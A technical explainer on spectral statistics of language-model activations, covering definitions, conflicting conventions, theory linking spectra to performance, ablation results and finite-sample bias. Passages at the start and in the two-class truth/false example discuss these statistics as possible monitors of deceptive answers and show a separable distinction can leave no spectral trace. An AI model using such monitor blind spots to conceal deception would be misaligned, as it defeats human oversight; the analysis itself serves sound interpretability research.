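# What spectral statistics of model activations can and cannot reveal about behaviour

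## What are effective rank, participation ratio and matrix entropy?

Spectral statistics of activations summarise how a neural network's internal states spread over the directions available to them. A researcher runs the network on many inputs, records the vector that some layer computes for each one, and measures how many directions those vectors vary along, and how unevenly. Researchers in signal processing, ecology, psychology and neuroscience measure the same thing in their own data, under different names. The statistics can be computed from activations alone, without labels or a benchmark, so one that tracked capability, or changed when a model gave a wrong or deceptive answer, would be a convenient way to monitor language models. The usual candidates are effective rank, participation ratio and matrix entropy. They are more closely related than their names suggest, but researchers compute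 them from different matrices and under conflicting conventions, so two papers that both report an "effective rank" may have measured quite different things.

### From hidden states to a spectrum

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces one vector per token, called the token's hidden state, and each coordinate of that vector is the value of one hidden unit. An activation matrix collects such vectors into N rows, one per token or input, and d columns, one per hidden unit. Each row is a point in a space with d axes, so the matrix describes N points in that space.

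The next step is usually to centre the data by subtracting each column's average from every value in that column, which puts the middle of the cloud at the origin. The centred data then give the covariance matrix, a d-by-d table whose entry for units j and k is the average, over all rows, of the product of their centred values. The diagonal entries are the units' variances, and the other entries show which units rise and fall together.

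Any covariance matrix has d perpendicular directions, called eigenvectors, along which the data are uncorrelated. The variance along each eigenvector is its eigenvalue. The first eigenvector points in the direction where the data vary most, and each later one points in the direction where they vary most among those perpendicular to all the earlier ones. The eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂, …, listed in decreasing order, are the spectrum, and their sum is the total variance.

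The points (10, 1), (10, −1), (11, 0) and (9, 0) show why centring matters. Their mean is (10, 0). After centring, the variance is 0.5 along each axis, so the cloud looks two-dimensional. Without centring, the same calculation gives 100.5 and 0.5, and the cloud looks almost like a line, because the largest eigenvalue mostly reflects the cloud's distance from the origin. Hidden states often share a large common mean, so the same problem can arise with them.

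Some authors start instead from the Gram matrix, an N-by-N table of inner products between rows. Up to a constant factor, it has the same non-zero eigenvalues as the d-by-d matrix built from the same rows, so the choice only affects how much computation is needed. Centring the rows beforehand, however, can change the results.

One can also standardise every unit to unit variance, which replaces covariances with correlations. Del Giudice (2020) explains in *Effective Dimensionality*, a tutorial for psychologists, that the variables with the largest variance dominate when covariances are used, while correlations give every variable the same weight. Psychologists often need correlations because their scales are arbitrary. Most work on language models keeps covariances, so a few units with very large variance can dominate the result.

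### Counting directions of unequal width

The ordinary rank of a matrix counts the non-zero eigenvalues. For real activations that is nearly useless, since a trace of noise makes every eigenvalue non-zero and a direction with a millionth of the variance counts as much as the widest one. A graded count needs each direction's share of the total variance:

pᵢ = λᵢ / (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)

The shares are non-negative and sum to one, so we can treat them as probabilities and compute their entropy, which measures how evenly a distribution is spread. Exponentiating the entropy gives the number of directions with equal shares that would have the same entropy. Del Giudice notes that ecologists have done this for decades to find the "effective number of species" in a habitat. For example, a forest with ten species in which one makes up 95% of the trees has an effective number only slightly above one.

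In 2007 Roy and Vetterli, in *The Effective Rank*, brought the idea to matrices. They worked in signal processing and wanted a version of rank that varies smoothly, so that a numerical optimiser could push it down. Applied to the shares above, their definition reads

effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

The effective rank lies between 1 and the ordinary rank. It is 1 only when a single direction holds all the variance, and it equals the ordinary rank only when all the non-zero singular values are equal. Multiplying the matrix by a non-zero constant or rotating the space doesn't change it. For example, the covariance matrix of two highly correlated variables has rank two, but its effective rank is only slightly above one.

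The participation ratio does the same job with squares:

participation ratio = (Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ²

and the stable rank is simpler still:

stable rank = (Σ λᵢ) / λ₁

If the eigenvalues are 4, 2, 1 and 1, they sum to 8 and their shares are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. The entropy is 1.75 × ln 2, so the effective rank is 2 to the power 1.75, or 3.36. The participation ratio is 64/22, or 2.91, and the stable rank is 8/4 = 2. All of these numbers correctly describe the same activations, so it makes little sense to ask which is the true dimensionality.

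What connects them is a family of entropies due to Alfréd Rényi, with an adjustable order q:

H_q = (1 / (1 − q)) × log Σ pᵢ^q

At q = 0, the exponential of the Rényi entropy is the number of non-zero eigenvalues, which is the ordinary rank. As q approaches 1, the Rényi entropy becomes the Shannon entropy, whose exponential is the effective rank. At q = 2 the entropy is −log Σ pᵢ², and its exponential, 1/Σ pᵢ², is the participation ratio. As q goes to infinity, the exponential approaches 1/p₁, the stable rank, which depends only on the largest share, p₁.

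A higher order therefore gives less weight to the small eigenvalues. In the example, the leading direction holds half of the variance but accounts for 16/22, or 73%, of the sum of squares. At order 10 it would account for 99.9% of the corresponding sum. For any given spectrum, raising the order never raises the count. In the example, the measures fall from 3.36 to 2.91 to 2 as the order rises.

Comparing two spectra is less straightforward. Suppose a second cloud has the same total variance of 8, with one eigenvalue of 5 and thirty of 0.1.

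| Measure | Spectrum 4, 2, 1, 1 | Spectrum 5, then thirty of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Rank (order 0) | 4 | 31 |
| Effective rank (order 1) | 3.36 | 6.94 |
| Participation ratio (order 2) | 2.91 | 2.53 |
| Stable rank (order infinity) | 2.00 | 1.60 |

The second cloud has about twice as many dimensions as the first by effective rank, but fewer by participation ratio. Both results are correct, because the second cloud has a more dominant leading direction and a much longer tail.

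One spectrum majorises another if its running total of shares, added from the largest downward, is at least as high at every step. By every order of Rényi entropy, the first spectrum then has no more dimensions than the second. The measures can disagree only when the running totals cross, as they do here (4, 6, 7, 8 against 5, 5.1, 5.2, 5.3 and so on). A study that reports only one measure and finds a change could usefully check for a crossing.

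Effective rank and participation ratio can disagree in real networks. In *Spectral Scaling Laws in Language Models*, Jha and Reagen (2025) trained LLaMA-style models of 70, 130 and 250 million parameters from scratch. They varied the width of the feed-forward blocks, the parts of each layer that process tokens one at a time, and measured the covariance spectrum of the activations inside. Effective rank grew nearly in proportion to width, with fitted exponents of about 0.87, 1.07 and 0.87 for the three sizes. The participation ratio grew more slowly, with exponents of about 0.44, 0.60 and 0.41, and with far more scatter. Doubling the width therefore roughly doubled the effective rank but raised the participation ratio by only a third to a half. They interpret this to mean that extra width mostly adds directions of low variance. Seeing this takes both measures, because effective rank alone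 would suggest that the network fills its new space, and the participation ratio alone would suggest that it leaves it largely unused.

Del Giudice recommends the order-1 measure for general use, the participation ratio when a conservative figure is wanted, and the stable rank almost never, because it discards everything after the first eigenvalue. This is sensible advice for describing a questionnaire, but for activations it is better to choose a measure based on the change one expects. High orders are best for detecting a new dominant direction, and low orders for detecting a slow rise in variance along minor directions.

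### Matrix entropy

Matrix entropy is the same family before exponentiation. Sanchez Giraldo, Rao and Principe (2012), in *Measures of Entropy from Data Using Infinitely Divisible Kernels*, wanted to measure the entropy of a dataset without first estimating the probability distribution behind it, which is hard in many dimensions. They take a kernel, a function that scores how similar two data points are, and fill an N-by-N matrix A with the scores for all pairs, scaled so that the diagonal sums to one. The entropy of order q is then

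S_q(A) = (1 / (1 − q)) × log₂ tr(A^q)

where tr, the trace, is the sum of the diagonal. Since the trace of A^q equals the sum of the eigenvalues raised to the power q, this is the Rényi entropy of the eigenvalues. It is zero when the matrix has rank one, as it does when all the points are identical, and log₂ N when each point resembles only itself.

With a nonlinear similarity function, such as a Gaussian, matrix entropy can detect structure that no covariance matrix contains. Work on language models mostly doesn't use such functions. *Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025), a study of which layers hold the most useful representations, uses the plain inner product as its similarity function, so the similarity matrix is the Gram matrix of the hidden states. Matrix entropy of order 1 is then the logarithm of effective rank, and order 2 is the logarithm of the participation ratio,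 provided that the measures being compared use the same rows and the same centring. The formula in *Layer by Layer* doesn't subtract the mean, so it gives the four points around (10, 0) an effective rank of 1.03 instead of 2.

Papers report entropy in either bits (logarithms to base 2) or natural units, so values can only be compared after checking the units. For example, the spectrum 4, 2, 1, 1 has an order-1 entropy of 1.75 in bits and 1.21 in natural units.

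The participation ratio, the order-2 case, does not require computing eigenvalues, because the trace of A² is the sum of the squared entries of A. If every row has length one, the entries of the Gram matrix are cosines, and the participation ratio is N² divided by the sum of squared cosines over all pairs of rows. A low participation ratio then means that pairs of inputs tend to point in similar or opposite directions.

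The arithmetic above shows that smaller eigenvalues have less influence at larger orders. A remark in an appendix to *Layer by Layer* states the reverse, but *Entropy-Lens* (Ali, Caso and colleagues, 2026) correctly states that low orders favour rare outcomes and high orders favour the most probable ones. However, *Entropy-Lens* applies Rényi's formula to the probabilities a model assigns to possible next tokens, not to the eigenvalues of a covariance matrix. This next-token entropy can be low even when the model's hidden states spread over hundreds of directions.

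### The spectral exponent

Another summary describes the shape of the spectrum instead of counting directions. In many networks the eigenvalues fall off roughly as a power of their position in the list:

λᵢ ∝ i^(−α)

The spectral exponent α measures how steeply the spectrum falls. A power law is a straight line on a plot with logarithmic axes, so researchers fit a line to the spectrum and take the negative of its slope as α. A larger α means faster decay and fewer important directions.

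The exponent α has one advantage. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) point out in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* that it does not depend on the number of hidden units, while effective rank does. The participation ratio also depends on width. With α fixed at 1, the participation ratio is 34 for a layer of 1,000 units and 48 for a layer of 4,000, although the two spectra have the same shape. Comparing either measure across models of different width therefore mixes up differences in spectral shape with differences in width.

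Estimating α requires an extra assumption, that the power law holds, and an extra choice of which part of the spectrum to fit. For the cloud with one eigenvalue of 5 and thirty of 0.1, a line through all 31 points gives α = 0.45, and leaving out the first point gives zero. This case is extreme because the spectrum is nothing like a power law, but the choice of range also affects α in ordinary spectra. Arputharaj, Jönsson and Eilertsen (2026), in *A Comparative Study of Label-free Representation Quality Metrics in Deep Learning*, warn about this and fit every model over the same range, from the tenth eigenvalue up to 90% of the width. Their exponents are therefore comparable with each other, but not with those from studies that fit another range.

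### Eigenvalues or singular values

The most troublesome difference in convention concerns the term "effective rank". Roy and Vetterli defined it for any matrix, using that matrix's singular values. The singular values of the centred activation matrix are, up to a constant factor, the square roots of the covariance eigenvalues, so they scale with the standard deviation in each principal direction rather than the variance. The singular values of the covariance matrix are the eigenvalues themselves. The same definition therefore gives one effective rank for the activation matrix and another for its covariance matrix.

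For the eigenvalues 4, 2, 1 and 1, the singular values are 2, 1.41, 1 and 1. Their shares are about 0.37, 0.26, 0.18 and 0.18, which are more even than before, so the effective rank is 14% higher, at 3.83 instead of 3.36. The increase is much larger for the spectrum with the long tail, from 6.94 to 25.5, because taking square roots raises small values relative to large ones.

Both versions are called RankMe. Garrido and colleagues, who proposed RankMe in 2023, normalise singular values, as do Arputharaj and colleagues. Li and colleagues instead normalise the eigenvalues of the covariance, as does *Logic Before Language* (2026), a study of training models on formal derivations before ordinary text. Values from the two versions are not directly comparable. One version can even rise while the other falls, for the same reason that two orders of entropy can disagree.

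The difference also contradicts a theorem in *Layer by Layer*, which states that the effective rank of an activation matrix is at most the exponential of its order-1 matrix entropy, citing Roy and Vetterli's definition. In the running example, the effective rank of the data matrix is 3.83 and the exponential of the entropy is 3.36, so the inequality fails. The error is in the first step of the proof, which assumes that the singular values and the eigenvalues each sum to one, then uses the fact that each eigenvalue is the square of a singular value. These conditions can hold together only if there is a single non-zero singular value. For example, singular values of 0.5 and 0.5 sum to one, but their squares sum to 0.5. Rescaling the eigenvalues to sum to one is what changes the result.

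With the rescaling done properly, squaring moves weight toward the largest directions. The eigenvalue shares majorise the singular-value shares, and the true statement is the reverse:

exp(S₁) ≤ effective rank of the data matrix

with equality when all the non-zero singular values are equal. This matters for how one reads the claim that Skean and colleagues draw from the theorem, that a large effective rank implies high entropy. It need not, as the pair 25.5 and 6.94 shows. The entropies they report are unaffected, since they compute those straight from the eigenvalues.

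Stable rank has a milder version of this problem. Its usual formula squares the singular values of the data matrix, which gives the covariance eigenvalues, and the result for the running example is 2. If the formula is applied to the covariance matrix instead, the eigenvalues are squared again and the result is 1.38. From here on, effective rank means the version computed from covariance eigenvalues, except where a study uses a different one.

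### Which vectors go into the matrix

The researcher must choose what the rows of the activation matrix represent, and that choice determines what these measures describe.

One option is to compute the spectrum from the tokens of a single prompt. *Diff-eRank* (Wei, Tan and colleagues, 2024) builds a covariance matrix for each sentence from its token vectors, after centring each vector and scaling it to length one so that long vectors don't dominate. It averages the entropies over sentences and then exponentiates, which gives the geometric mean of the effective ranks, and subtracts the trained model's value from that of an untrained copy. The prompt entropy of Skean and colleagues is also computed per prompt. These measures reflect how differently a model represents the parts of one text. They are also limited by prompt length, because a prompt of twenty tokens cannot produce more than twenty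 non-zero eigenvalues.

The matrix can also contain one vector per prompt, for many prompts. Li and colleagues use the last token's hidden state at the last layer, from which the model predicts the next token. Skean and colleagues average the token vectors in each prompt and call the entropy of the resulting matrix dataset entropy. In both cases, the spectrum reflects how the model's representations differ between whole prompts, so it depends on which prompts are used. The same model would produce different spectra for a corpus of recipes and a corpus of general web text.

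The two kinds of measure can move independently. If a model gives every token in a prompt the same vector but gives each prompt a different vector, its prompt entropy is zero and its dataset entropy is high. If it instead spreads each prompt's tokens widely around an average shared by all prompts, its prompt entropy is high and its dataset entropy is low. Jha and Reagen pool all the tokens in a training batch. For prompts of equal length, the pooled covariance is the average covariance within prompts plus the covariance of the prompt averages, so a change in the pooled spectrum could come from either part.

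The rows of the matrix can also be a model's answers to the same question, sampled many times. The spectrum then describes how varied the answers are, and could be used to gauge uncertainty or creativity. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) show why this use needs caution in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* For each of twelve topics, they collected 750 metaphors from 15 language models. They turned every answer into a vector with a separate text-embedding model, so the vectors are not hidden states of the models that wrote the answers. Four in five answers about "time" compared it to a river. Judged by the similarity between answers from the same model, "time" was the least diverse topic, but it was the second most diverse by effective rank and the most diverse by participation ratio.

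This happens because every measure in the Rényi family first divides by the total variance. The time metaphors form a tight cluster, and the little scatter that remains is spread over many directions. Effective rank reflects the number of directions but not the size of the scatter. Total variance is therefore the first thing to check when judging whether a set of answers agree or whether a network's states have "collapsed".

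### Activations and weights

Papers also report effective ranks for a network's weights, the matrices learned in training. *Logic Before Language* reports both kinds, using RankMe for activations and stable rank for weights. A weight spectrum doesn't depend on the network's input. It lists how strongly a matrix can stretch vectors in different directions, whether or not any activations point in those directions.

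If a layer multiplies its inputs by a matrix W, and the inputs have covariance C, then the outputs have covariance W C Wᵀ. The output spectrum therefore depends on both W's singular values and how W's directions line up with those of the data. For example, suppose W stretches one direction by 2 and another by 1, and the inputs have variances of 4 and 1 along these directions. If W stretches the direction with variance 4 by 2, the output variances are 16 and 1, and the participation ratio is 1.12. If W instead stretches the direction with variance 1 by 2, the output variances are 4 and 4, and the participation ratio is 2, even though W's singular values are the same.

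Something like this seems to happen when developers turn a pretrained model into an assistant. Qi, Tang and Zhu (2026), in *GRRR*, compared weights before and after this post-training in 12 chains of models, from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. The lists of singular values before and after each transition had a cosine similarity above 0.9999. This is a weak test, because cosine similarity ignores uniform scaling and depends mostly on the largest values. They also ran a more direct test, removing the part of each weight change that rescales singular values and keeping the rest. In 24 of the 25 cases where post-training had clearly helped, the modified model stayed within 4.3 points of the original post-trained model on an average of five mathematics benchmarks. The exception, a small model trained to imitate the far larger DeepSeek-R1, lost 20.3 points.

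Activation spectra do change during post-training. Li and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning, which trains on example answers, spreads variance over more directions, and that reinforcement learning on checkable answers concentrates it. They studied different models from Qi and colleagues, so the comparison is not controlled, but the two results are compatible because weights can rotate without changing their singular values, and the rotation still affects the activations.

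Evidence about weight spectra therefore does not transfer to activation spectra. For example, *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026) reports that many underperforming models have an unembedding matrix with a high effective rank. This matrix turns the final hidden state into scores for the next token. The finding is a reason to distrust its effective rank as a sign of model quality, but it is not evidence about the spectra of the same models' activations.

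### Curved clouds

Covariance measures only how data vary along straight directions. Intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point on the curve or surface that holds the data, even if it bends. The usual estimators use distances between near neighbours. Arputharaj and colleagues, for instance, use the ratio of each point's distances to its two nearest neighbours, a method that gives somewhat low estimates when the true dimension exceeds about 20.

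Effective dimensionality and intrinsic dimension can differ enormously. As a single number t runs around a circle, the hundred coordinates cos t, sin t, cos 2t, sin 2t and so on up to sin 50t trace a closed curve, so the intrinsic dimension is 1. But the coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance, so effective rank, participation ratio and stable rank all equal 100. Intrinsic dimension can also be the larger of the two. A solid cloud with variances 4, 2, 1 and 1 has an intrinsic dimension of 4, since it takes four coordinates to place a point in it, but an effective rank of 3.36. Del Giudice therefore insists that effective dimensionality is not an approximation of intrinsic dimension. Noise also raises effective dimensionality by weakening the correlations among variables, while an estimate of intrinsic dimension is meant to exclude noise.

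## What can a spectrum say about behaviour in principle?

Rotating a cloud of activations does not change its spectrum. If Q is a rotation matrix and every hidden state h becomes Qh, the covariance C becomes QCQᵀ, which has the same eigenvalues as C but eigenvectors rotated by Q. Effective rank, participation ratio and the spectral exponent depend only on the eigenvalues, so they stay the same. They measure how variance is spread across directions, but not what those directions encode or whether later layers use them.

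The rest of the network does depend on direction. Suppose the next layer computes its output from the first coordinate of h and ignores the second. If a researcher rotates the cloud by 90 degrees, so that the two coordinates swap, without changing the next layer, the output will depend on the original second coordinate instead of the first, so the behaviour changes even though the spectrum stays the same.

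Networks can also have different spectra and behave identically. Multiplying one coordinate by 100 and dividing the next layer's weights on it by 100 leaves the output unchanged for every input. But it makes the variance along that coordinate 10,000 times larger, which cuts the participation ratio of a 4,096-dimensional cloud with equal variance in every direction from 4,096 to about 2. Language models rescale their hidden states between layers, so they don't allow this change quite so freely. Still, whether two networks' spectra match doesn't logically determine whether their behaviour does, so any link between spectra and behaviour has to come from how networks happen to learn.

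### A two-class example

Suppose a layer has 4,096 hidden units and receives two equally common classes of input, such as true and false statements. Within each class the activations are Gaussian, with a variance of 1 in every direction. The class means lie 4 standard deviations apart along one direction and coincide along all the others. The best linear classifier puts its boundary halfway between the means, 2 standard deviations from each, and classifies 97.7% of inputs correctly.

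Now pool the classes and compute the spectrum. Each class mean is 2 units from the overall mean, which adds 2² = 4 to the variance along the class direction. That eigenvalue is therefore 5 and the other 4,095 are 1:

participation ratio = (4,095 + 5)² / (4,095 + 25) ≈ 4,080

Without the class difference, the participation ratio would be 4,096. The difference changes it by 0.4%, even though a classifier can separate the classes almost perfectly. Effective rank changes even less, falling to 4,092.

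The stable rank does drop, from 4,096 to 820, because it depends on the largest eigenvalue. However, a single Gaussian cloud with a variance of 5 along one direction has the same spectrum but no classes. If some unrelated direction already had a variance of 50, the stable rank would barely change.

Shrinking the class direction by a factor of √5, so that its total variance is 1, removes all trace of the classes from the spectrum. The gap between the means and the spread within each class shrink together, so the classifier is still right 97.7% of the time, but all 4,096 eigenvalues are equal. No spectral statistic of any order can distinguish this cloud from one without classes. Computing a separate spectrum for each class doesn't help either, because the classes differ only in their means, which centring removes.

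Real distinctions account for widely varying shares of the variance in activations. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) used linear probes, which are linear classifiers trained on labelled activations, to find the direction that best separates true from false statements. At layer 25, this direction accounted for 0.5% to 29% of the variance across nine tasks, and about 1% or less in five of them. In seven of the nine, some perpendicular direction accounted for more.

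Variance is a poor guide to importance even when a network computes two things equally well. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network that learned to classify inputs by an easy, linear feature and by a hard, nonlinear one. It classified unseen inputs perfectly on both, but in the layer just before the output, the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one only about 5%. The gap narrowed when the network learned the hard feature first, so variance partly reflects the order of learning. The network has only two outputs, so at most two dimensions of that layer can affect its behaviour, however much the others vary. Lampinen and colleagues still see reason to study representations, since the high-variance features did influence the network's behaviour, but they worry about what such analyses miss.

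A model may not use the information that a successful probe finds. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) analyses probes fitted by ordinary least squares. Such a probe weights each principal direction by its covariance with the label divided by its variance, so a direction with tiny variance can get a large weight. These probes tend to find directions that predict the label but don't change the model's output as expected when a researcher alters them. The 97.7% in the example therefore shows that the information is present, but finding out whether later layers use it requires an intervention.

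### Theories that link spectra to performance

There are also serious theoretical reasons to expect a link between spectra and performance. They rest on different assumptions about the task, and most of the disagreement about spectral statistics is about whether those assumptions hold.

The oldest is a counting theorem that Thomas Cover published in 1965. Take p points in N dimensions and consider every way to split them into two classes. Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, shows by induction that a flat boundary through the origin can produce

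2 × Σ C(p − 1, i), summed from i = 0 to N − 1

of the 2^p possible splits, where C(p − 1, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from p − 1. For three points in a plane, this gives 6 of the 8 splits. When p is no larger than N, every split is possible, and when p = 2N, exactly half are. In 4,096 dimensions, a linear classifier can therefore produce any labelling of 4,096 points and half of all labellings of 8,192. This is the usual basis for the intuition that higher-dimensional activations let later layers draw more distinctions.

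The theorem counts all labellings equally, so it assumes nothing about how the task aligns with the spectrum. Its only condition is that any N or fewer of the points are linearly independent. Rescaling the axes doesn't change the count, so the N in the theorem is the ordinary rank. The theorem covers only the given points and guarantees nothing about new ones.

Regression theory does use the sizes of the eigenvalues. *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (Bartlett, Long and colleagues, 2019) gives conditions under which a linear model can fit noisy training labels perfectly and still predict well. A model with more parameters than examples has many perfect fits, and the conditions apply to the one with the smallest coefficients. For n examples, the stable rank of the whole spectrum must be small compared with n, or the fit recovers too little of the true signal. The participation ratio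 of the eigenvalues that remain after removing the k largest must be large compared with n, where k is also small compared with n. The label noise then spreads over many low-variance directions, where it adds little prediction error.

A high participation ratio for the whole spectrum is neither necessary nor sufficient to meet the theory's conditions. Suppose n is 1,000. A spectrum with one eigenvalue of 1 and a million eigenvalues of one millionth has a participation ratio of only 4, but it meets the conditions well because its tail has a participation ratio of a million. A flat spectrum with a million eigenvalues of 1 also has a participation ratio of a million, but the fit recovers only about a thousandth of the true coefficients. Li and colleagues cite this work as theoretical support for their spectral measures, but the result concerns two numbers from different parts of the spectrum,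 not the effective rank of the whole.

The assumption about alignment enters through the squared length of the true coefficient vector. The bound grows with this quantity, so it is only useful when the target doesn't put large coefficients on low-variance directions. For example, a direction with a variance of 0.0001 and a coefficient of 100 contributes as much to the output as one with a variance of 1 and a coefficient of 1, but it adds 10,000 times as much to the squared length. Later layers of a network can have weights like that. Bartlett and colleagues also caution that their theorem doesn't directly apply to deep networks, even in the idealised case where very wide networks behave like linear models.

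*Benign Overfitting and the Geometry of the Ridge Regression Solution* (2025) extends the idea to binary classification, using a similar condition on the tail. *An Agnostic View on the Cost of Overfitting in (Kernel) Ridge Regression* (2023) drops the target from the analysis by comparing an overfitted model with the best-regularised model on the same task. The spectrum then limits how much worse the overfitted model can be, but the best-regularised model's own performance still depends on the task.

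Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2020), in *Spectral Bias and Task-Model Alignment Explain Generalization in Kernel Regression*, put the alignment into the formula. Kernel regression predicts from the similarity between a new input and the training examples. After P examples, the average fitted coefficient along a direction with eigenvalue η is a fraction

Pη / (Pη + κ)

of the true one, where κ is the same for all directions. When a direction has reached 90% of its true coefficient, another with a hundredth of the eigenvalue has reached only about 8%. A task is therefore easy to learn if most of what it requires lies along the leading directions. To measure this, they add up the share of the target's variance that lies in the first few directions.

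In their experiments, the eigenvalues were nearly identical for telling handwritten 0s from 1s and for telling 8s from 9s, but the error fell much faster for 0s and 1s because more of that task lay along the leading directions. Under another kernel, handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, also had similar spectra but very different alignment. The theory predicts the learning curves accurately, so these results are good evidence that the spectrum is not enough to predict them without the alignment.

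The best argument that high dimensionality itself helps comes from Sorscher, Ganguli and Sompolinsky (2022), in *Neural representational geometry underlies few-shot concept learning*. They study a simple learner that averages the activations for m examples of each of two new concepts, then assigns a new input to the nearer average. With activations from ResNet50, an image-recognition network, it was right 92.0% of the time after one example per concept and 98.6% after five. The concepts were ones that the network had never seen in training. When the two clouds are equally large, the error on concept a depends mainly on

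SNR = ½ S / √(1/(Dm) + O_b/m + O_a)

Here S is the squared distance between the centres relative to the size of the clouds, and D is the participation ratio of concept a's cloud. O_a and O_b measure how much each cloud spreads along the line between the centres. A higher D reduces the noise because distances between random points are more alike in higher dimensions. This benefit fades as m grows, and Sorscher and colleagues call it unique to few-shot learning.

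In this theory, S, O_a and O_b describe how the task lies in the space, and they cannot be determined from any spectrum of the pooled activations. In addition, D is defined for a single concept's cloud, whereas studies of language models usually pool activations from many kinds of text.

In the two-class example, each class has the highest possible D, 4,096, but S is small because the distance between the means is tiny compared with the total spread. The nearest-average learner's calculated accuracy is about 53% with one example per class, 57% with five and 95% with 1,000. Keeping only the informative direction reduces D to 1 but raises accuracy with one example per class to about 95%. A higher D helps if S stays the same, but adding uninformative directions makes S smaller.

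Which of these terms matters most seems to depend on the system. *Variation in the geometry of concept manifolds across human visual cortex* (St-Yves, Kay and Naselaris, 2024) found that differences in classification accuracy between regions of human visual cortex came from the distance between centres, while differences across most layers of deep networks came from dimensionality.

### Removing the leading directions

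A more direct way to find where a language model's useful information is would be to delete parts of its hidden states. Li and colleagues did this for six models, either removing the 10 or 50 directions with the most variance or keeping only those. They then measured accuracy on SciQ, a set of four-option science exam questions, where guessing would give 0.25.

| Model | Intact | Top 10 removed | Top 50 removed | Only top 10 kept | Only top 50 kept |
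|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 0.838 | 0.849 | 0.835 | 0.225 | 0.318 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.866 | 0.855 | 0.859 | 0.232 | 0.324 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.884 | 0.880 | 0.873 | 0.219 | 0.317 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.896 | 0.893 | 0.906 | 0.202 | 0.327 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 0.953 | 0.943 | 0.954 | 0.199 | 0.326 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.970 | 0.966 | 0.970 | 0.155 | 0.308 |

Removing the leading directions never changed accuracy by more than 0.011. Keeping only the top 10 put every model below chance, and keeping the top 50 put them only slightly above it. The leading directions are therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for this task.

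The comparison is uneven, though, because the two tests remove very different numbers of directions. Pythia-1B has 2,048 hidden units, so keeping only the top 10 directions removes the other 2,038. A fairer test would also keep 50 directions from the tail, or remove as many directions from the tail as from the top. Without that, the results don't show that a typical minor direction matters more than a leading one. Scores as low as 0.155 also suggest that truncation did more than remove information. The truncated states were probably so unlike normal ones that the output layer responded to them oddly.

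Other tasks can give the opposite result. *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* (2026) found that keeping only the 64 leading directions barely affected probes that compare class averages. It then used the same cut for other kinds of linear classifier, on the grounds that the remaining directions hold negligible variance. That step is riskier because those classifiers can amplify a low-variance direction that is informative.

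Some related evidence comes from weights. *Small Singular Values Matter* (Staats, Thamm and Rosenow, 2024) found that the smallest singular values of weight matrices can look unimportant before a model is fine-tuned for a task, but removing them after fine-tuning clearly hurts performance. In some matrices, the corresponding directions also lined up with eigenvectors of the activation covariance.

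The ablation is a particular problem for measures that give most of their weight to large eigenvalues. Suppose a layer has 2,048 directions and its eigenvalues fall off as 1/i. Removing the top 10 raises the participation ratio from 41 to 294, while keeping only the top 10 lowers it to 5.5. Both edits change the ratio by a factor of about seven, but in the SciQ test, removing the top directions was nearly harmless and keeping only the top directions destroyed performance. Removing the top 10 also raises the stable rank about sevenfold, from 8 to 58. Effective rank is less sensitive, but it still nearly triples, from 281 to 774.

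Li and colleagues conclude that the result supports measures of the full spectrum, such as effective rank and the spectral exponent, over measures of the top few directions. This is reasonable up to a point, since a measure that excludes the tail would miss directions that these models need. But they also report that SciQ accuracy tended to be higher at training checkpoints with a lower effective rank. A model may need most of its directions to answer well, yet not answer better when variance is spread more evenly among them.

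## How does the number of samples change the answer?

Researchers have to estimate a spectrum from a limited number of inputs, and estimates from few inputs are too low on average. This finite-sample bias can reverse a comparison between two models.

### Why few inputs give a low estimate

A single observation spans only one direction, so its participation ratio is always 1, whatever the true value. Bretherton, Widmann and colleagues (1999) use this case in *The Effective Number of Spatial Degrees of Freedom of a Time-Varying Field* to explain why short records give misleading estimates. They used the same formula, under another name, to count independent patterns in weather maps. The participation ratio of T observations cannot exceed T, or T − 1 if their mean is subtracted.

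The estimate can be too low even when it is well below that limit, because the squared-cosine formula for rows of length one (N² divided by the sum of squared cosines over all pairs) also counts each row's pairing with itself. Suppose the true value is 200 and there are 100 inputs centred on zero. The squared cosine between two different inputs then averages 1/200, so the 9,900 pairs of different inputs add 49.5 to the sum. The 100 self-pairs each add 1, for a total of 100. The estimate is therefore 10,000/149.5, or about 67, with self-pairs making up two thirds of the denominator. With 10,000 inputs, self-pairs make up only 2% of the denominator and the estimate is 196.

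The same error shows up in the eigenvalues. Chance alignments among a few inputs make the largest eigenvalues too large and the smallest too small, so the variance looks more concentrated than it is. (The Marchenko–Pastur law, which the next section covers, describes this spreading for unstructured data.)

Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, derive an approximation that also allows for a limited number of units:

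1 / (naive participation ratio) ≈ 1/P + 1/Q + 1/γ

Here P is the number of inputs, Q is the number of units and γ is the value that unlimited inputs and units would give. The left side is an average over random samples. The approximation assumes that P, Q and γ are all large, that every row has about the same length, and that every column does too. For a layer of 4,096 units it gives these estimates:

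| Inputs | True value 50 | True value 200 | True value 800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 33 | 66 | 87 |
| 1,000 | 47 | 160 | 401 |
| 10,000 | 49 | 187 | 627 |
| Unlimited | 49 | 191 | 669 |

With 100 inputs, a sixteenfold range of true values shrinks to less than a threefold range of estimates.

The last row stays below the true values because of the 1/Q term. That term matters for brain recordings, where an experimenter sees only a small sample of a region's neurons. A researcher with access to a language model sees every unit in the layer, so the last row is the layer's own participation ratio, which is usually the number of interest.

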